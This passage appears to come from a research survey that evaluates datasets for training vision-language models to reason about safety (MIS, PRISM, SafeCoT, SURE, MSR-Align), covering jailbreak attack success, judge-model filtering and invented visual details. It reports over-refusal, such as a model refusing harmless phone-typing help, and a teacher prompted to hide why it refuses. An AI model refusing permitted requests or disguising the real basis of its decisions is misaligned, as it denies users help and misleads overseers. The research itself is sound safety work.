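| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | None | 19.67 | 4.00 | 15.67 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | VLGuard | 30.33 | 21.33 | 9.00 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | VLGuard-R | 28.67 | 2.33 | 26.34 |

The models trained on plain refusals were far too cautious, but their responses did depend on the picture. InternVL warned or refused in 60.33 per cent of unsafe cases and 36.67 per cent of safe ones. Training it on reasoning labels made both rates much lower but left the difference between them unchanged, so it showed no clear gain in telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

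The difference shrank in one of the other two models, Qwen, and grew a great deal in the other, MiMo. Another team had trained the plain-refusal version of Qwen that Ding and colleagues used, so the labels may not be the only thing that changed. MiMo reasons at length before it answers, and its training data included a thought process even when the final response was a plain refusal. Its comparison therefore tests the form of the final response more than whether the training data contained reasoning.

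MSSBench's scoring may also hide part of the benefit. Models trained on reasoning labels often help but add a warning, which lowers their accuracy on safe cases. In one example, a model trained on MIS gave tips on tennis grip but pointed out that the player in the picture was a young child, and the judge marked the response wrong.

Two sample outputs show that a model can refuse based on an accurate description of an image. When asked how to type faster on a phone, Qwen2-VL-7B trained on VLGuard said the picture showed a person using a phone, linked phones to disinformation, and refused. In the matching unsafe case, it drafted a text message, while the MIS-trained version warned about texting while driving.

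### The model trained on MIS

Ding and colleagues' final method, MIRage, fine-tunes a model on the MIS training set plus 500 ordinary question-and-answer examples. The main results for InternVL2.5-8B are below.

| Test | Before | After MIRage |
|---|---|---|
| MIS-easy, attack success (%) | 80.12 | 0.24 |
| MIS-hard, attack success (%) | 84.51 | 0.20 |
| MIS-real, attack success (%) | 76.00 | 0.00 |
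| FigStep, attack success (%) | 38.80 | 0.60 |
| SIUO, safe responses (%) | 24.85 | 71.26 |
| MSSBench, safe cases correct (%) | 99.67 | 87.67 |
| MSSBench, unsafe cases correct (%) | 3.00 | 40.00 |
| Five general benchmarks, average accuracy (%) | 60.47 | 61.30 |

Prompting alone was far less effective. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step raised its attack success rate on MIS-easy from 90.03 to 95.88 per cent, and asking it to assess safety first lowered the rate only to 70.57 per cent. ECSO, the defence that converts images into text, did not help InternVL on MIS-easy.

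The near-zero rates on MIS are limited evidence, because every MIS test case is harmful and a model that always refused would also score zero. Ding and colleagues in effect showed this when they had GPT-4o rewrite the training labels to begin with "I'm sorry". The model trained on these labels had an attack success rate of 0.00 on all three parts of MIS, but its accuracy on MSSBench's safe cases fell to 43.67 per cent. $g$ was 27.67 points with the original labels and 16.34 with the rewritten ones. This comparison is better evidence for the reasoning labels than the one with VLGuard, though it is unclear how much of the analysis GPT-4o kept after the apology.

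To separate reasoned responses from refusals, Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each response correctly identified the objects in both pictures. By this measure, 99.34 per cent of the MIRage model's responses on MIS-easy were safe and named the right objects. This is encouraging and more than Lou and colleagues measured for their students, but a response that names both objects correctly can also describe a third that is in neither picture.

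The study's "hallucination rate", which was 0.00 after MIRage, counts responses that are incomplete or irrelevant, or that claim not to see the objects. The judge's instructions have no category for a fluent response that confidently names the wrong object, so the rate does not include such inventions.

Another experiment removed the pictures from training and restored the original questions, which named the objects. Attack success on MIS-easy was 34.03 per cent, and accuracy on MSSBench's unsafe cases was 14.67 per cent. Training with pictures clearly helped, but it is harder to tell whether the student needed those particular pictures, because Ding and colleagues did not train a version with blank or mismatched ones.

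Training on MIRage caused much less over-refusal than training on VLGuard. The oversensitivity score on MOSSBench rose from 5.67 to 20.33 with MIRage and to 87.33 with VLGuard. Some increase with MIRage is unsurprising, since about 89 per cent of its training examples are harmful and none of its two-picture requests has a safe counterpart.

Ding and colleagues attribute the safety gains mainly to better visual reasoning, but better reasoning across images may not be enough to make a model safer. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues later tested 19 models on 2,676 multi-image cases and found that models with more advanced multi-image reasoning could be more vulnerable.

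## PRISM and SafeCoT: a full caption step or a minimal rationale

The teacher models used for Think in Safety and MIS could include as much or as little image description as they generated. Two other groups decided in advance how their traces should handle the image, and they chose opposite approaches. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *PRISM* to give every trace a separate step for describing the image. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argued in *SafeCoT* that a short rationale built from a known risk category is enough. In practice, PRISM's teacher omits the description from many harmful examples, and many of SafeCoT's short rationales still include claims about the image.

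### PRISM's four stages

PRISM's teacher, GPT-4o, writes each trace in response to four prompts.

1. **Problem.** GPT-4o receives only the text of the request. It states the intent and names any violation of the safety policy.
2. **Caption.** It now examines the image. If it judged the intent safe, it briefly describes the parts of the image that bear on the request. If not, it writes that it cannot describe the image.
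3. **Reasoning.** It combines the two analyses and looks for harm that appears only when text and image come together.
4. **Output.** It answers, or refuses and names the concern.

Tailoring the caption to the request fixes one weakness of Think in Safety, whose captioner was not given the request. When the user asks about packing "this" into small bags, a captioner given that request may be more likely to include the label on the bag of flour, but it may also be more likely to report a scale that isn't in the image.

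The caption is useful in one sample trace. A user claims to be developing a game, asks for help filling in text on a screen, and supplies a list of swapped words. The caption describes white text on a black screen reading "dumplings to burger pancakes a falafel". In its reasoning, the model swaps the words back, finds instructions for insulting someone, and cites a harassment rule. The refusal would make no sense without the quoted words, which anyone with the picture can check.

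In another sample, the picture itself is supposed to be the problem. The user asks to know more about it, and the Caption section contains a refusal on privacy grounds instead of a description, so a reader can't tell whether the picture shows anything private.

Li and colleagues collected about 7,000 unsafe examples. They took some from BeaverTails-V, VLGuard and SPA-VL, and made about 3,000 themselves by hiding harmful instructions through word swaps, encoding or rotation. The teacher generated traces for 5,000 examples, and 3,000 remained after they checked the format and removed traces that helped with a harmful request or contradicted the known label. That is a large loss given that the teacher had received the human-annotated category, and they do not break it down by cause. None of the checks they describe compares the caption with the image. They then added 3,000 harmless examples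 from LLaVA-CoT, a general reasoning dataset.

### Preference pairs from a tree search

After supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They produced the pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores alternative continuations and spends more effort on those that have scored well.

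The search starts from 1,500 harmful and 500 harmless image-request pairs. The fine-tuned model writes three versions of the Problem stage, then three captions for a chosen Problem, and so on, so each complete trace is a path through a four-level tree. To decide which branch to extend, the search picks the stage $r$ with the highest value of

$$
\frac{Q(r)}{N(r)} + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of } r)}{N(r)}},
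$$

where $Q$ is the total reward so far and $N$ the number of visits. The first term is the average reward, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. GPT-4o scores each new stage. After at most 200 rounds, the procedure compares alternatives at the same level and keeps a pair if the better one has a reward of at least 0.8 and leads by more than 0.4. This gave 10,000 pairs.

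On harmful examples, the safety reward applies only to the stage that earned it, so a good caption is not penalised if the model then helps with a harmful request. On harmless examples, the reward for helpfulness passes back up the tree, so a caption that leads to a good answer is also rewarded. In tests on Qwen2-VL, keeping the safety reward local gave an attack success rate of 6.0 per cent on MIS and a score of 48.9 on MM-Vet-v2, a general test of image understanding. Passing the safety reward back as well gave 11.0 per cent and 43.1.

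GPT-4o rates the caption's factual correctness only for harmless examples, by comparing it with a reference text. For harmful examples, the scoring prompt covers whether the safety decision suits the question and whether the description is useful in context, but not whether the description is true. Describing the image in response to an unsafe question gets the lowest score. When the text looks innocent and is harmful only in combination with the image, a caption that invents a relevant object could get full marks.

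The published scoring prompt has fields for the question and the response but none for the image, though GPT-4o may have received the image separately. Li and colleagues also had four judge models rank the pairs, and any two judges agreed on at least 88.5 per cent of the pairs. They take this as evidence that the rewards reflect objective safety properties. But judges that all answer the same questions can agree even if none of them checks a caption against the image.

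### What PRISM's caption contributes

Training on PRISM cut Qwen2-VL's attack success rate on MIS-hard from 78.02 to 11.29 per cent. Training on VLGuard cut it further, to 7.33 per cent, but lowered the model's MM-Vet-v2 score from 54.4 to 17.7, compared with 48.9 after PRISM. Li and colleagues rely on this general test to show that PRISM avoids over-refusal. They did not run MOSSBench or MSSBench, whose harmless requests are much more likely to provoke a needless refusal.

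Li and colleagues also made the trained model skip stages. Attack success on MIS-hard rose from 11.3 per cent to 14.5 without the caption, 19.3 without the Problem stage, and 29.5 without both. Skipping only the caption made a small difference, perhaps because the model still has the image and can describe it elsewhere. In one sample output, the Problem section already lists what a flowchart contains, although the teacher wrote that section without seeing images. A test with deliberately false captions would show how far the later stages rely on them, but they did not run one.

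### SafeCoT's short rationales

Ma and colleagues start from the fact that most datasets of unsafe inputs already attach a risk category to each example. They took 2,030 such examples, most of them from MM-SafetyBench, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary ones. They then compared three kinds of training label:

- **Bare refusals**, such as "Sorry, I cannot help you with that."
- **Templates.** For each category, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision wrote a few explanations without seeing any image or request. Training then picks one at random.
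- **Image-based rationales.** The same model receives the image, the request and the category, and briefly explains why the input may cause that harm.

A template doesn't have to describe the image, as in "This content violates {risk_category}, so I cannot assist". But seven of the nine templates printed in the paper include some statement about the image, a few of them softened by "may" or "appears to". The teacher had no image, so these statements can match the picture only by chance.

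In one training example, the user asks how to persuade vulnerable people to take dangerous substances. The template label describes the image as depicting "unsafe stunts or activities that lack proper safety measures". The image-based label describes a shelf of vitamins and supplements. If that description is correct, the template label is false. The image-based label is grounded in the image but gives a poor reason for refusing, because it warns about taking too many vitamins and does not address the plan to manipulate people. Ma and colleagues describe no filtering that would catch either fault.

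They tested the students on 300 requests from MSSBench, each paired with a safe and an unsafe picture. The table gives $g$, which is how much the picture changes the refusal rate, calculated from the accuracies they report with a language model as judge.

| Model | No safety training | Bare refusals | Templates | Image-based rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 11.0 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 |
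| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.0 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| SmolVLM | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20.6 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.2 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 18.8 |

Surprisingly, the templates column shows that training on text written without any picture made all four students more responsive to pictures than training on bare refusals did. This does not necessarily mean that they learned to use the pictures. After training on bare refusals, LLaMA accepted only 0.25 per cent of the safe cases, so its answers could hardly vary with the picture. After training on templates, it accepted 67 per cent.

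Image-based rationales did even better in three of the four models, so letting the teacher see the picture probably helps. But the amount of training data mattered about as much. When Ma and colleagues cut LLaMA's unsafe template examples from 2,030 to 100, $g$ rose from 18.7 to 37.4, close to the 40.8 reached with image-based rationales and the full set.

These scores count only acceptances and refusals. A LLaMA student trained on image-based rationales was asked about the basic skills for sailing. It described a white sailboat and a snowy mountain but gave no advice, yet Ma and colleagues present this as helpful guidance. For the unsafe picture, it wrote that the image shows "hazardous content, like the improper use of equipment or dangerous physical actions". The refusal is correct but does not identify the danger in that picture.

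### More claims or fewer

A caption shows what the model perceived. If it wrongly describes a scale beside the flour, an auditor can find the mistake and check whether the later reasoning used it. But a longer description has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each visual claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A rationale with two claims is then free of error about 90 per cent of the time, and a caption with ten claims only about 60 per cent, even though the average share of true claims is the same.

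A rationale that names only the policy category cannot misdescribe the image, but it also gives an auditor no description to check against the image. A model could write "this violates the policy on physical harm" whether it read the image correctly, misread it or ignored it. SafeCoT's templates are worse because they add visual claims that are too vague to be useful but can still be false.

For auditing, I would expect the most useful trace to contain a few specific claims, namely those the verdict depends on.

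 PRISM's prompt comes close to asking for this, but only when the teacher has not already judged the request unsafe.

### Writing a trace to fit a known label

A teacher model that is given the risk category before it describes an image may also fit its description to that category. For example, it might mention a scale when the category is "drugs" but leave it out when the same image is labeled "privacy". This can happen in a long caption or a single sentence, and a filter that checks only verdicts will miss it.

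Ma and colleagues say they supply the category to reduce hallucination. The category may well stop the teacher from naming the wrong type of risk, but it also pushes the teacher to find that risk in the picture. Given a privacy label and a photograph of a phone on a keyboard, LLaMA suggested that the user might be in a public place and not protecting the messages. Given the label "Bloody" and a still from the film *Gremlins*, it advised people to keep a safe distance from the creature and evacuate the area.

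The wording of a category label can add content to a template. The template prompt for privacy calls the category "Privacy Violence", apparently a slip for "Privacy Violation", and one of the resulting templates says the image may depict physical assault "in a private setting".

The prompts differ in how strongly they steer the teacher's answer. PRISM has the teacher judge whether the request violates a policy, so it can answer no, although the finished trace must agree with the label. SafeCoT has it explain why the input may cause a given harm. *SURE* (Gou, Dong and colleagues, 2025) goes further by telling the teacher to refuse and to hide that it received this instruction.

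SURE trains models on 538 harmful instructions typeset as images, along with 620 harmless examples. For the harmful ones, GPT-4o receives a prompt stating that the input is a jailbreak and that it must refuse. It must explain the visual clues before giving an answer, without mentioning this warning, so the trace reads as though the clues led to the refusal. The risk of hallucinated clues is limited with typeset text because the harmful words really are in the image. The risk is greater in MLLM-SCoT-Plus, a later set of over 5,000 traces by Grok-2-vision whose images include photographs from VLGuard and SIUO. The SIUO prompt also supplies a written safety warning for each example.

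Gou and colleagues took a precaution against this problem only for 570 harmless general questions. They withheld the answer options and the correct answer from GPT-4o, kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, and then reviewed those by hand. For the other examples in the original set, researchers reviewed and revised each trace as they generated it. For MLLM-SCoT-Plus, Gou and colleagues report several rounds of manual verification and filtering but don't state a criterion for keeping a trace.

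They also had two commercial models rate the traces from 1 to 5, and almost all received a 5. Accuracy to the image was one of four criteria, but the single score does not show how accurately the traces described the image. One printed sample pairs a question about llamas on an aeroplane with a trace that describes the image as a question about cucumbers practising law. The mismatch may be a mistake in the figure rather than in the dataset.

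SURE's safety results are strong on jailbreaks but weak on SIUO, where the picture matters most. DeepSeek-VL-7B's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 35.21 to 1.03 per cent, while its refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless cases rose only from 1.61 to 2.51 per cent. DeepSeek-VL-7B's SIUO score rose from 23.95 to 32.34, but the other two models each gained only 0.6 points, about one question in 167. The jailbreak results for MLLM-SCoT-Plus are unusable as printed, because all six pairs of figures match the paper's figures for another model, GLM-4V-9B.

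None of the three groups measured how often a known label changes the teacher's description of the image. They could have tested this by giving the teacher the same image and request with two different categories, or with none, and comparing the descriptions.

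## MSR-Align: filtering traces with a judge model

Xia and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used GPT-4o to filter the reasoning traces in MSR-Align, which they built in 2025. GPT-4o scores each trace on several criteria, including how accurately it refers to the image, and only traces with full marks stay in the dataset. The automatic filters in Think in Safety and PRISM check whether a trace reaches the expected decision, but not whether it describes the image correctly.

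Xia and colleagues warn that when a model links a phrase to the wrong part of an image, its later reasoning can build on the mistake and reach an unsafe conclusion. They think the risk is greatest when the model attributes an intent, identity or action to someone in the image. But they did not measure how many such mistakes GPT-4o catches, so it is unclear how much the filter helps.

### How the traces are made

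The image-instruction pairs come from BeaverTails-V and a second source that Xia and colleagues call PKU-Alignment. It is unclear what this second source is, because PKU-Alignment is the name of the research group behind BeaverTails-V. Each pair belongs to one of 20 risk categories. Each category has a policy document that states an objective, such as preventing the encouragement of crime, and lists rules with typical refusals.

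An unspecified vision-language model first writes a short description that relates the instruction to the image. The teacher then uses the image, instruction, description, category and policy to write the three-part trace of image, rule and justification.

In the paper's pipeline diagram, the teacher is told to describe the picture first. If the image and request are safe, it then answers normally. Otherwise it names the risk category, points out the violated rules and gives a safe response. PRISM's teacher skips the description when a request looks unsafe, so MSR-Align's harmful examples should give an auditor more to check than PRISM's. Xia and colleagues mention "the bottle on the left" as a typical visual reference, which is specific enough to check against the picture.

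The written description brings back part of the problem with captions. If it wrongly places a digital scale beside the spilled flour from the earlier example, the teacher can look at the photograph and leave the scale out, which R1 could not do in Think in Safety, but it can also copy the scale from the description. *Teach to Reason Safely*, a later analysis of vision-language models that reason at length, found that one cause of their safety problems is "visual attention drift", in which they rely less on the image. A teacher with this tendency would be more likely to rely on the description over the photograph.

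### What GPT-4o scores

GPT-4o gives each trace up to ten points on each of these criteria:

- **Safety compliance:** the final answer refuses or handles an unsafe request appropriately.
- **Policy relevance:** the trace applies the rules of the assigned category correctly and adds no irrelevant content.
- **Multimodal coherence:** references to the image are accurate, grounded and logically connected to the instruction.
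- **Sentence fluency:** the text is clear, smooth and free of repetition.

Only multimodal coherence directly concerns whether the visual description is true. Because the filter requires full marks, it rejects a trace that loses points on coherence alone. If it used the average instead, a trace with 7 for coherence and 10 for everything else would score 9.25 and could easily pass.

But the coherence score covers the whole trace and combines accuracy with logical connection. If an otherwise correct description includes a syringe that isn't in the image, GPT-4o has to judge how many points to deduct. Fact-by-fact verification avoids this by checking each visual statement separately. The criterion also covers only what the trace mentions, so a trace that leaves out the label on the flour bag could still get full marks.

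### Contradictions in the paper

Xia and colleagues write that GPT-4o assesses three axes and that a trace needs a 10 "in all three dimensions", but they list the four criteria above. They do not say which one is exempt. If fluency is exempt, this hardly matters here, but if coherence is exempt, the filter does not require an accurate description.

The number most likely comes from an earlier pipeline for text-only models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025, before MSR-Align) also generated traces from safety policies and had GPT-4o select the best. Their judge scored safety compliance, policy relevance and the accuracy of the reasoning. Xia and colleagues cite STAR-1 as an inspiration and may have added criteria without updating the count.

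The diagram also casts doubt on the full-marks rule. It shows a trace that GPT-4o scored 9, 10, 9 and 8, with an average of 9. The rule would exclude this trace, but the diagram shows no rejection. The diagram may only illustrate the scoring, or the actual filter may have used the average.

The paper also gives two sizes for the dataset, 1,000 and 11,930 samples. The larger number appears after the description of GPT-4o's filter and before a second step that removes examples from overrepresented categories. Perhaps 11,930 traces passed the filter and 1,000 remained after the second step, but Xia and colleagues introduce the larger number as the final size. The 1,000 figure could also have been carried over from STAR-1, which has about that many examples.

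MSR-Align contradicts itself about which model was the teacher, and this contradiction matters most for judging the filter. According to the text, R1-V, a vision-language model trained to reason, generated the traces, but according to the diagram's caption, GPT-4o did. The diagram itself seems to agree with the text, since it shows R1-V writing and GPT-4o scoring. If the caption is right, GPT-4o graded its own descriptions.

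The diagram's example also contains a mistake. The user asks whether a skull-like object in a picture proves alien life, and the category is false information, but the policy text underneath is about animal abuse. This may be only a drafting error. The same diagram shows that GPT-4o receives the image, instruction, trace and answer when it scores a sample, but not the policy. Without the policy, it would have trouble detecting that a trace had used the wrong one.

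### Safety results

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three small vision-language models on MSR-Align and on two existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, classed as safe.

| Student | Training data | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | SPA-VL | 67.15 | 67.71 | 57.53 |
| VLM-R1 | BeaverTails-V | 74.97 | 67.15 | 61.90 |
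| VLM-R1 | MSR-Align | 98.88 | 95.83 | 94.33 |
| InternVL2.5-1B-MPO | SPA-VL | 63.81 | 59.10 | 61.25 |
| InternVL2.5-1B-MPO | BeaverTails-V | 70.15 | 69.67 | 54.95 |
| InternVL2.5-1B-MPO | MSR-Align | 97.05 | 96.99 | 93.06 |
| R1-VL | SPA-VL | 55.42 | 63.37 | 58.73 |
| R1-VL | BeaverTails-V | 65.07 | 72.46 | 62.46 |
| R1-VL | MSR-Align | 96.78 | 95.03 | 94.74 |

The gains are large and consistent across all three students, but they may not come from better visual reasoning, because a student that refused every request would also score close to 100 on these tests. The comparison datasets are also weak baselines. Students trained on SPA-VL still gave unsafe responses about 40 per cent of the time on SPA-VL's own test, and Lou and colleagues had found that some of the dataset's preferred responses were risky.

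Xia and colleagues list VLGuard among the datasets they compared and write that models trained on it learned shallow refusal patterns, but their tables contain no VLGuard results. It would have been a harder comparison, since training on its plain refusals had already brought the success rates of several attacks close to zero. The safety table also leaves out the student models' scores before fine-tuning, so readers cannot check the claimed average improvement of more than 30 points.

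To test whether the students kept their general abilities, Xia and colleagues used MM-Vet, an earlier version of the image-understanding test that Li and colleagues ran on PRISM. VLM-R1's total score fell from 38.6 to 36.1 after training on MSR-Align, InternVL's from 32.1 to 30.0, and R1-VL's from 29.3 to 28.9. These are small losses, and they rule out a student that refuses nearly everything. The part of the test that measures recognition fell slightly for all three, so there is no sign that filtered traces taught the students to see better. (The table may also contain a copying error, because the rows for R1-VL and VLM-R1 trained on BeaverTails-V are identical in all seven figures.)

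As with PRISM, a general test of this kind is a poor check for over-refusal. Text-only results suggest that over-refusal should be tested directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1 raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6 to 36.4 per cent. MSR-Align may not have the same effect, but Xia and colleagues did not run a comparable test.

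MSR-Align also includes no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The students trained on MSR-Align differed from the others in their teacher, policies, reasoning format and filter. To isolate the effect of the coherence criterion, a developer could train one student on traces that passed all four criteria and another on an equal number chosen using only the other three. The developer would then have to check the students' image descriptions, since these could get worse without changing the safety score.

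### How many flawed traces get through

The formula for verdict filtering from the first section also applies to a judge model. As before, $q$ is the share of ungrounded traces before filtering, but $a$ is now the probability that the judge keeps an ungrounded trace, and $b$ is the probability that it keeps a grounded one.

Suppose 25 per cent of the traces contain an invented detail ($q=0.25$), and the judge keeps 20 per cent of those ($a=0.20$) and 90 per cent of the clean ones ($b=0.90$). Out of 1,000 traces, the filter keeps 50 flawed ones and 675 clean ones, so 6.9 per cent of the filtered dataset is still flawed. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions. All the figures are hypothetical, because nobody has measured these rates for MSR-Align.

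| Assumed filter | Flawed traces kept (per 1,000) | Clean traces kept (per 1,000) | Flawed share of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 750 | 25.0% |
| Rejects 80% of flawed and 10% of clean traces | 50 | 675 | 6.9% |
| Rejects 50% of flawed and 10% of clean traces | 125 | 675 | 15.6% |
| Rejects 27.5% of all traces at random | 181 | 544 | 25.0% |

The random filter discards as many traces as the one that catches 80 per cent of the flaws, but it does not improve accuracy. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of a good filter. Xia and colleagues call their filter "aggressive" but do not report how many traces it rejected, and even with that number, readers could not work out the share of flawed traces.

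If MSR-Align has 11,930 traces, about 820 would contain invented details at a flaw rate of 6.9 per cent, and about 1,860 would at 15.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues trained each student model for 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, so each student would train on every invented detail 100 times.

The other criteria can also change the share of kept traces that are flawed. If fluency is unrelated to accuracy, a strict fluency requirement removes flawed and clean traces in equal proportion, so the share stays the same. But an invented detail might make GPT-4o score a trace higher on policy relevance. "White powder beside a scale and two syringes" fits a drugs policy better than "white powder on a kitchen counter".

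Suppose the judge again catches 80 per cent of flawed traces on coherence, but the other criteria then keep 90 per cent of the remaining flawed traces and only 60 per cent of the remaining clean ones. The filtered set would have 45 flawed traces for every 405 clean ones. Applying the other criteria would therefore shrink the dataset but raise the share of traces with false descriptions from 6.9 to 10 per cent.

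### Errors that the teacher and judge share

A judge model can detect an invented scale only if it recognizes that the image contains no scale. If GPT-4o misidentified a kitchen radio as a scale when it wrote the trace, it may well repeat the error when it scores the trace, because it processes the same image with the same vision system and has learned the same associations between white powder and scales.

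Using R1-V as the teacher would reduce this problem but might not remove it. Xia and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the short descriptions. If it was also GPT-4o, it could have put the scale into the description, R1-V could have copied it into the trace, and GPT-4o could then have approved a trace containing its own mistake.

Models from different developers can also share errors, because they are trained on overlapping collections of web images and text in which some objects often appear together. Some images are also hard to read. If the printing on the flour bag is small and blurred, two models with nothing in common might both misread it. A judge can therefore describe most images accurately and still filter traces badly, because the flawed traces tend to come from images that are difficult for models.

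The trace can also mislead the judge. A model asked to describe a counter might not mention a scale, but it might accept that there is one after reading a fluent trace that mentions it. Having the judge describe the relevant part of the picture before it reads the trace can reduce this influence.

A second judge from another model family helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. With the filter that leaves 6.9 per cent of traces flawed, a second judge that catches 80 per cent of the remaining flawed traces would reduce the flawed share to 1.6 per cent. If it catches only 20 per cent of them, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first judge, the share drops only to 6.2 per cent. Both figures assume that the second judge also discards 10 per cent of the clean traces that passed the first.

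MSR-Align's final evaluation has a related weakness. GPT-4o selected the training traces, and GPT-4V, from the same company, scored the students' responses. If both models score answers higher for citing a policy, even one that doesn't apply, the filter would select traces that do this, and the evaluation would give higher scores to students that learned to do the same.

### Checking the judge with people

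Xia and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings. They could make one without having people review the whole dataset, by drawing 300 traces at random from those the judge kept and having people check every visual statement against the picture. If 6.9 per cent of the kept traces were flawed, they would expect to find about 21 flawed traces in the sample, and about 47 if the share were 15.6 per cent. The margin of error around the lower figure would be about three percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell the two rates apart.

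The reviewers would also need a sample of the rejected traces. In the example with the 80 per cent detection rate, the judge rejects 275 of every 1,000 traces, of which 200 are flawed and 75 are clean. With the results from both samples, the reviewers could estimate the share of flawed traces the judge caught and the share of clean traces it wrongly rejected.

The errors in such a test should come from the teacher's real output. Inserting false objects into correct traces would save time, but a judge that detects an implausible object, such as an elephant in a kitchen, may still miss a plausible one, such as a scale beside white powder. The teacher is much more likely to hallucinate plausible objects.

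A random sample of 300 has only about 15 traces for each of MSR-Align's 20 categories, too few to show that the judge works well in all of them. It might recognise invented weapons but accept invented drug equipment, for example. Reviewers could take larger samples from the categories where a small visual detail often decides whether a request is safe. Xia and colleagues have published their dataset, so other researchers could do this for the traces that passed, but they would also need the rejected traces to measure what the judge caught.

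## A 2026 audit of how often safety rationales invent visual facts

TiS, MIS, PRISM, SafeCoT and MSR-Align do not report how many false visual statements their traces contain. Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology counted such statements for safety guards. They split each guard's rationale into atomic facts and had another model, the verifier, check each fact against the image. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned without any special method, the verifier rejected an average of 19 to 27 per cent of the visual facts in each rationale, depending on the dataset.

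These guards classified memes, so the figures are only indirect evidence about training data. But similar models produce that data, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger version of the same model, which captioned the images for TiS.

### Methods, models and memes

The audit compares direct reasoning with eight published methods.

| Method | How it produces a rationale |
|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | The model describes the meme, explains step by step whether it is harmful, and gives a verdict. |
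| U-CoT+ | A model turns the meme into text, then reasons from the text and a set of written guidelines. |
| MIND | The system retrieves similar memes and derives rules from them. Two debaters and a judge then apply the rules. |
| ALARM | The model labels the clearest memes itself, compares them in pairs, and extracts cues for judging the rest. |
| Visual CoT | The model picks one region and answers from the full image plus a crop of that region. |
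| DyFo | A search explores regions that a separate object-locating model finds, and the views vote on the verdict. |
| ZoomEye | The model zooms in and out through a tree of sub-images until it is confident enough to answer. |
| DeepEyes | Reinforcement learning teaches the model to select and enlarge regions while it reasons. |
| Thyme | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach the model to run image operations while it reasons. |

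The last five belong to an approach called Think-with-Image, in which a model inspects parts of the picture before it answers. This might reduce invented visual details, since the model can look again at whatever it is unsure about.

Wang and colleagues used five open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, though they did not run every method on every model. Harm-C has about 3,500 memes on COVID-19, and Harm-P has about 3,500 on US politics. MAMI has 11,000 memes labelled for misogyny, and PrideMM has 5,063 about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Each meme has a harmful-or-benign label and a finer label for its target, type of harm or stance. None of the memes comes with a user's request like the one about the flour.

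### From a rationale to a score

To check the rationales, Wang and colleagues adapted FaithScore, a three-step procedure that Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) developed for general answers about images.

1. A text-only model, Qwen3-32B, splits the rationale into clauses and tags each one as descriptive or analytical. Analytical clauses, such as judgments about harm, drop out.
2. The same model breaks each descriptive clause into atomic facts, which may concern entities, relations, colours, counts or other attributes.
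3. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model, receives each fact with the image and answers yes or no.

The Visual Evidence Score (VES) is the share of facts that get a yes. For a rationale $r$ with atomic facts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ about an image $I$,

$$
\text{VES}(r, I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I),
$$

where $s(e_i, I)$ is 1 if the verifier finds the fact supported and 0 if it does not. The score for a dataset is the average over its rationales, so a rationale with three facts counts as much as one with thirty.

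The first invented trace about the flour photograph begins, "The image shows white powder on a counter beside a digital scale and two syringes." Its other two sentences are about the user's aims and the reason for refusing, so step 1 should remove them. Step 2 could then produce nine facts.

| Atomic fact | Type | Supported by the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| There is powder. | Entity | Yes |
| There is a counter. | Entity | Yes |
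| The powder is white. | Colour | Yes |
| The powder is on the counter. | Relation | Yes |
| There is a digital scale. | Entity | No |
| There are syringes. | Entity | No |
| There are two syringes. | Count | No |
| The powder is beside the scale. | Relation | No |
| The powder is beside the syringes. | Relation | No |

The VES is 4/9, or 44 per cent. The score depends on how finely step 2 divides the sentence. If the model had extracted only "white powder on a counter", "a digital scale" and "two syringes", the same trace would score 33 per cent.

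### Better verdicts with worse descriptions

With direct reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a VES of 73.3 on Harm-C, 76.4 on Harm-P, 81.4 on MAMI and 75.7 on PrideMM. Methods designed to improve its verdicts mostly did so, but they rarely improved its descriptions. Wang and colleagues ran seven of the eight methods on this model, giving 28 comparisons with direct reasoning across the four datasets. Accuracy rose in 22 comparisons, but VES fell in 19 of those.

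Many of the drops in VES are small, and the tables give no confidence intervals. The drop is clearest for U-CoT+, which had a lower VES than direct reasoning for every model on every dataset. Each cell below gives the figure for direct reasoning first, then the figure for U-CoT+.

| Model | Measure | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | 66.4 → 72.0 | 56.9 → 57.1 | 71.4 → 71.4 | 60.2 → 60.9 |
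| | VES | 73.3 → 63.9 | 76.4 → 68.4 | 81.4 → 77.9 | 75.7 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Accuracy | 60.5 → 72.6 | 60.3 → 60.6 | 69.3 → 73.3 | 62.5 → 66.7 |
| | VES | 69.1 → 59.1 | 74.5 → 65.3 | 80.6 → 68.8 | 73.8 → 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | 65.0 → 70.6 | 58.3 → 57.5 | 71.8 → 71.0 | 66.3 → 68.0 |
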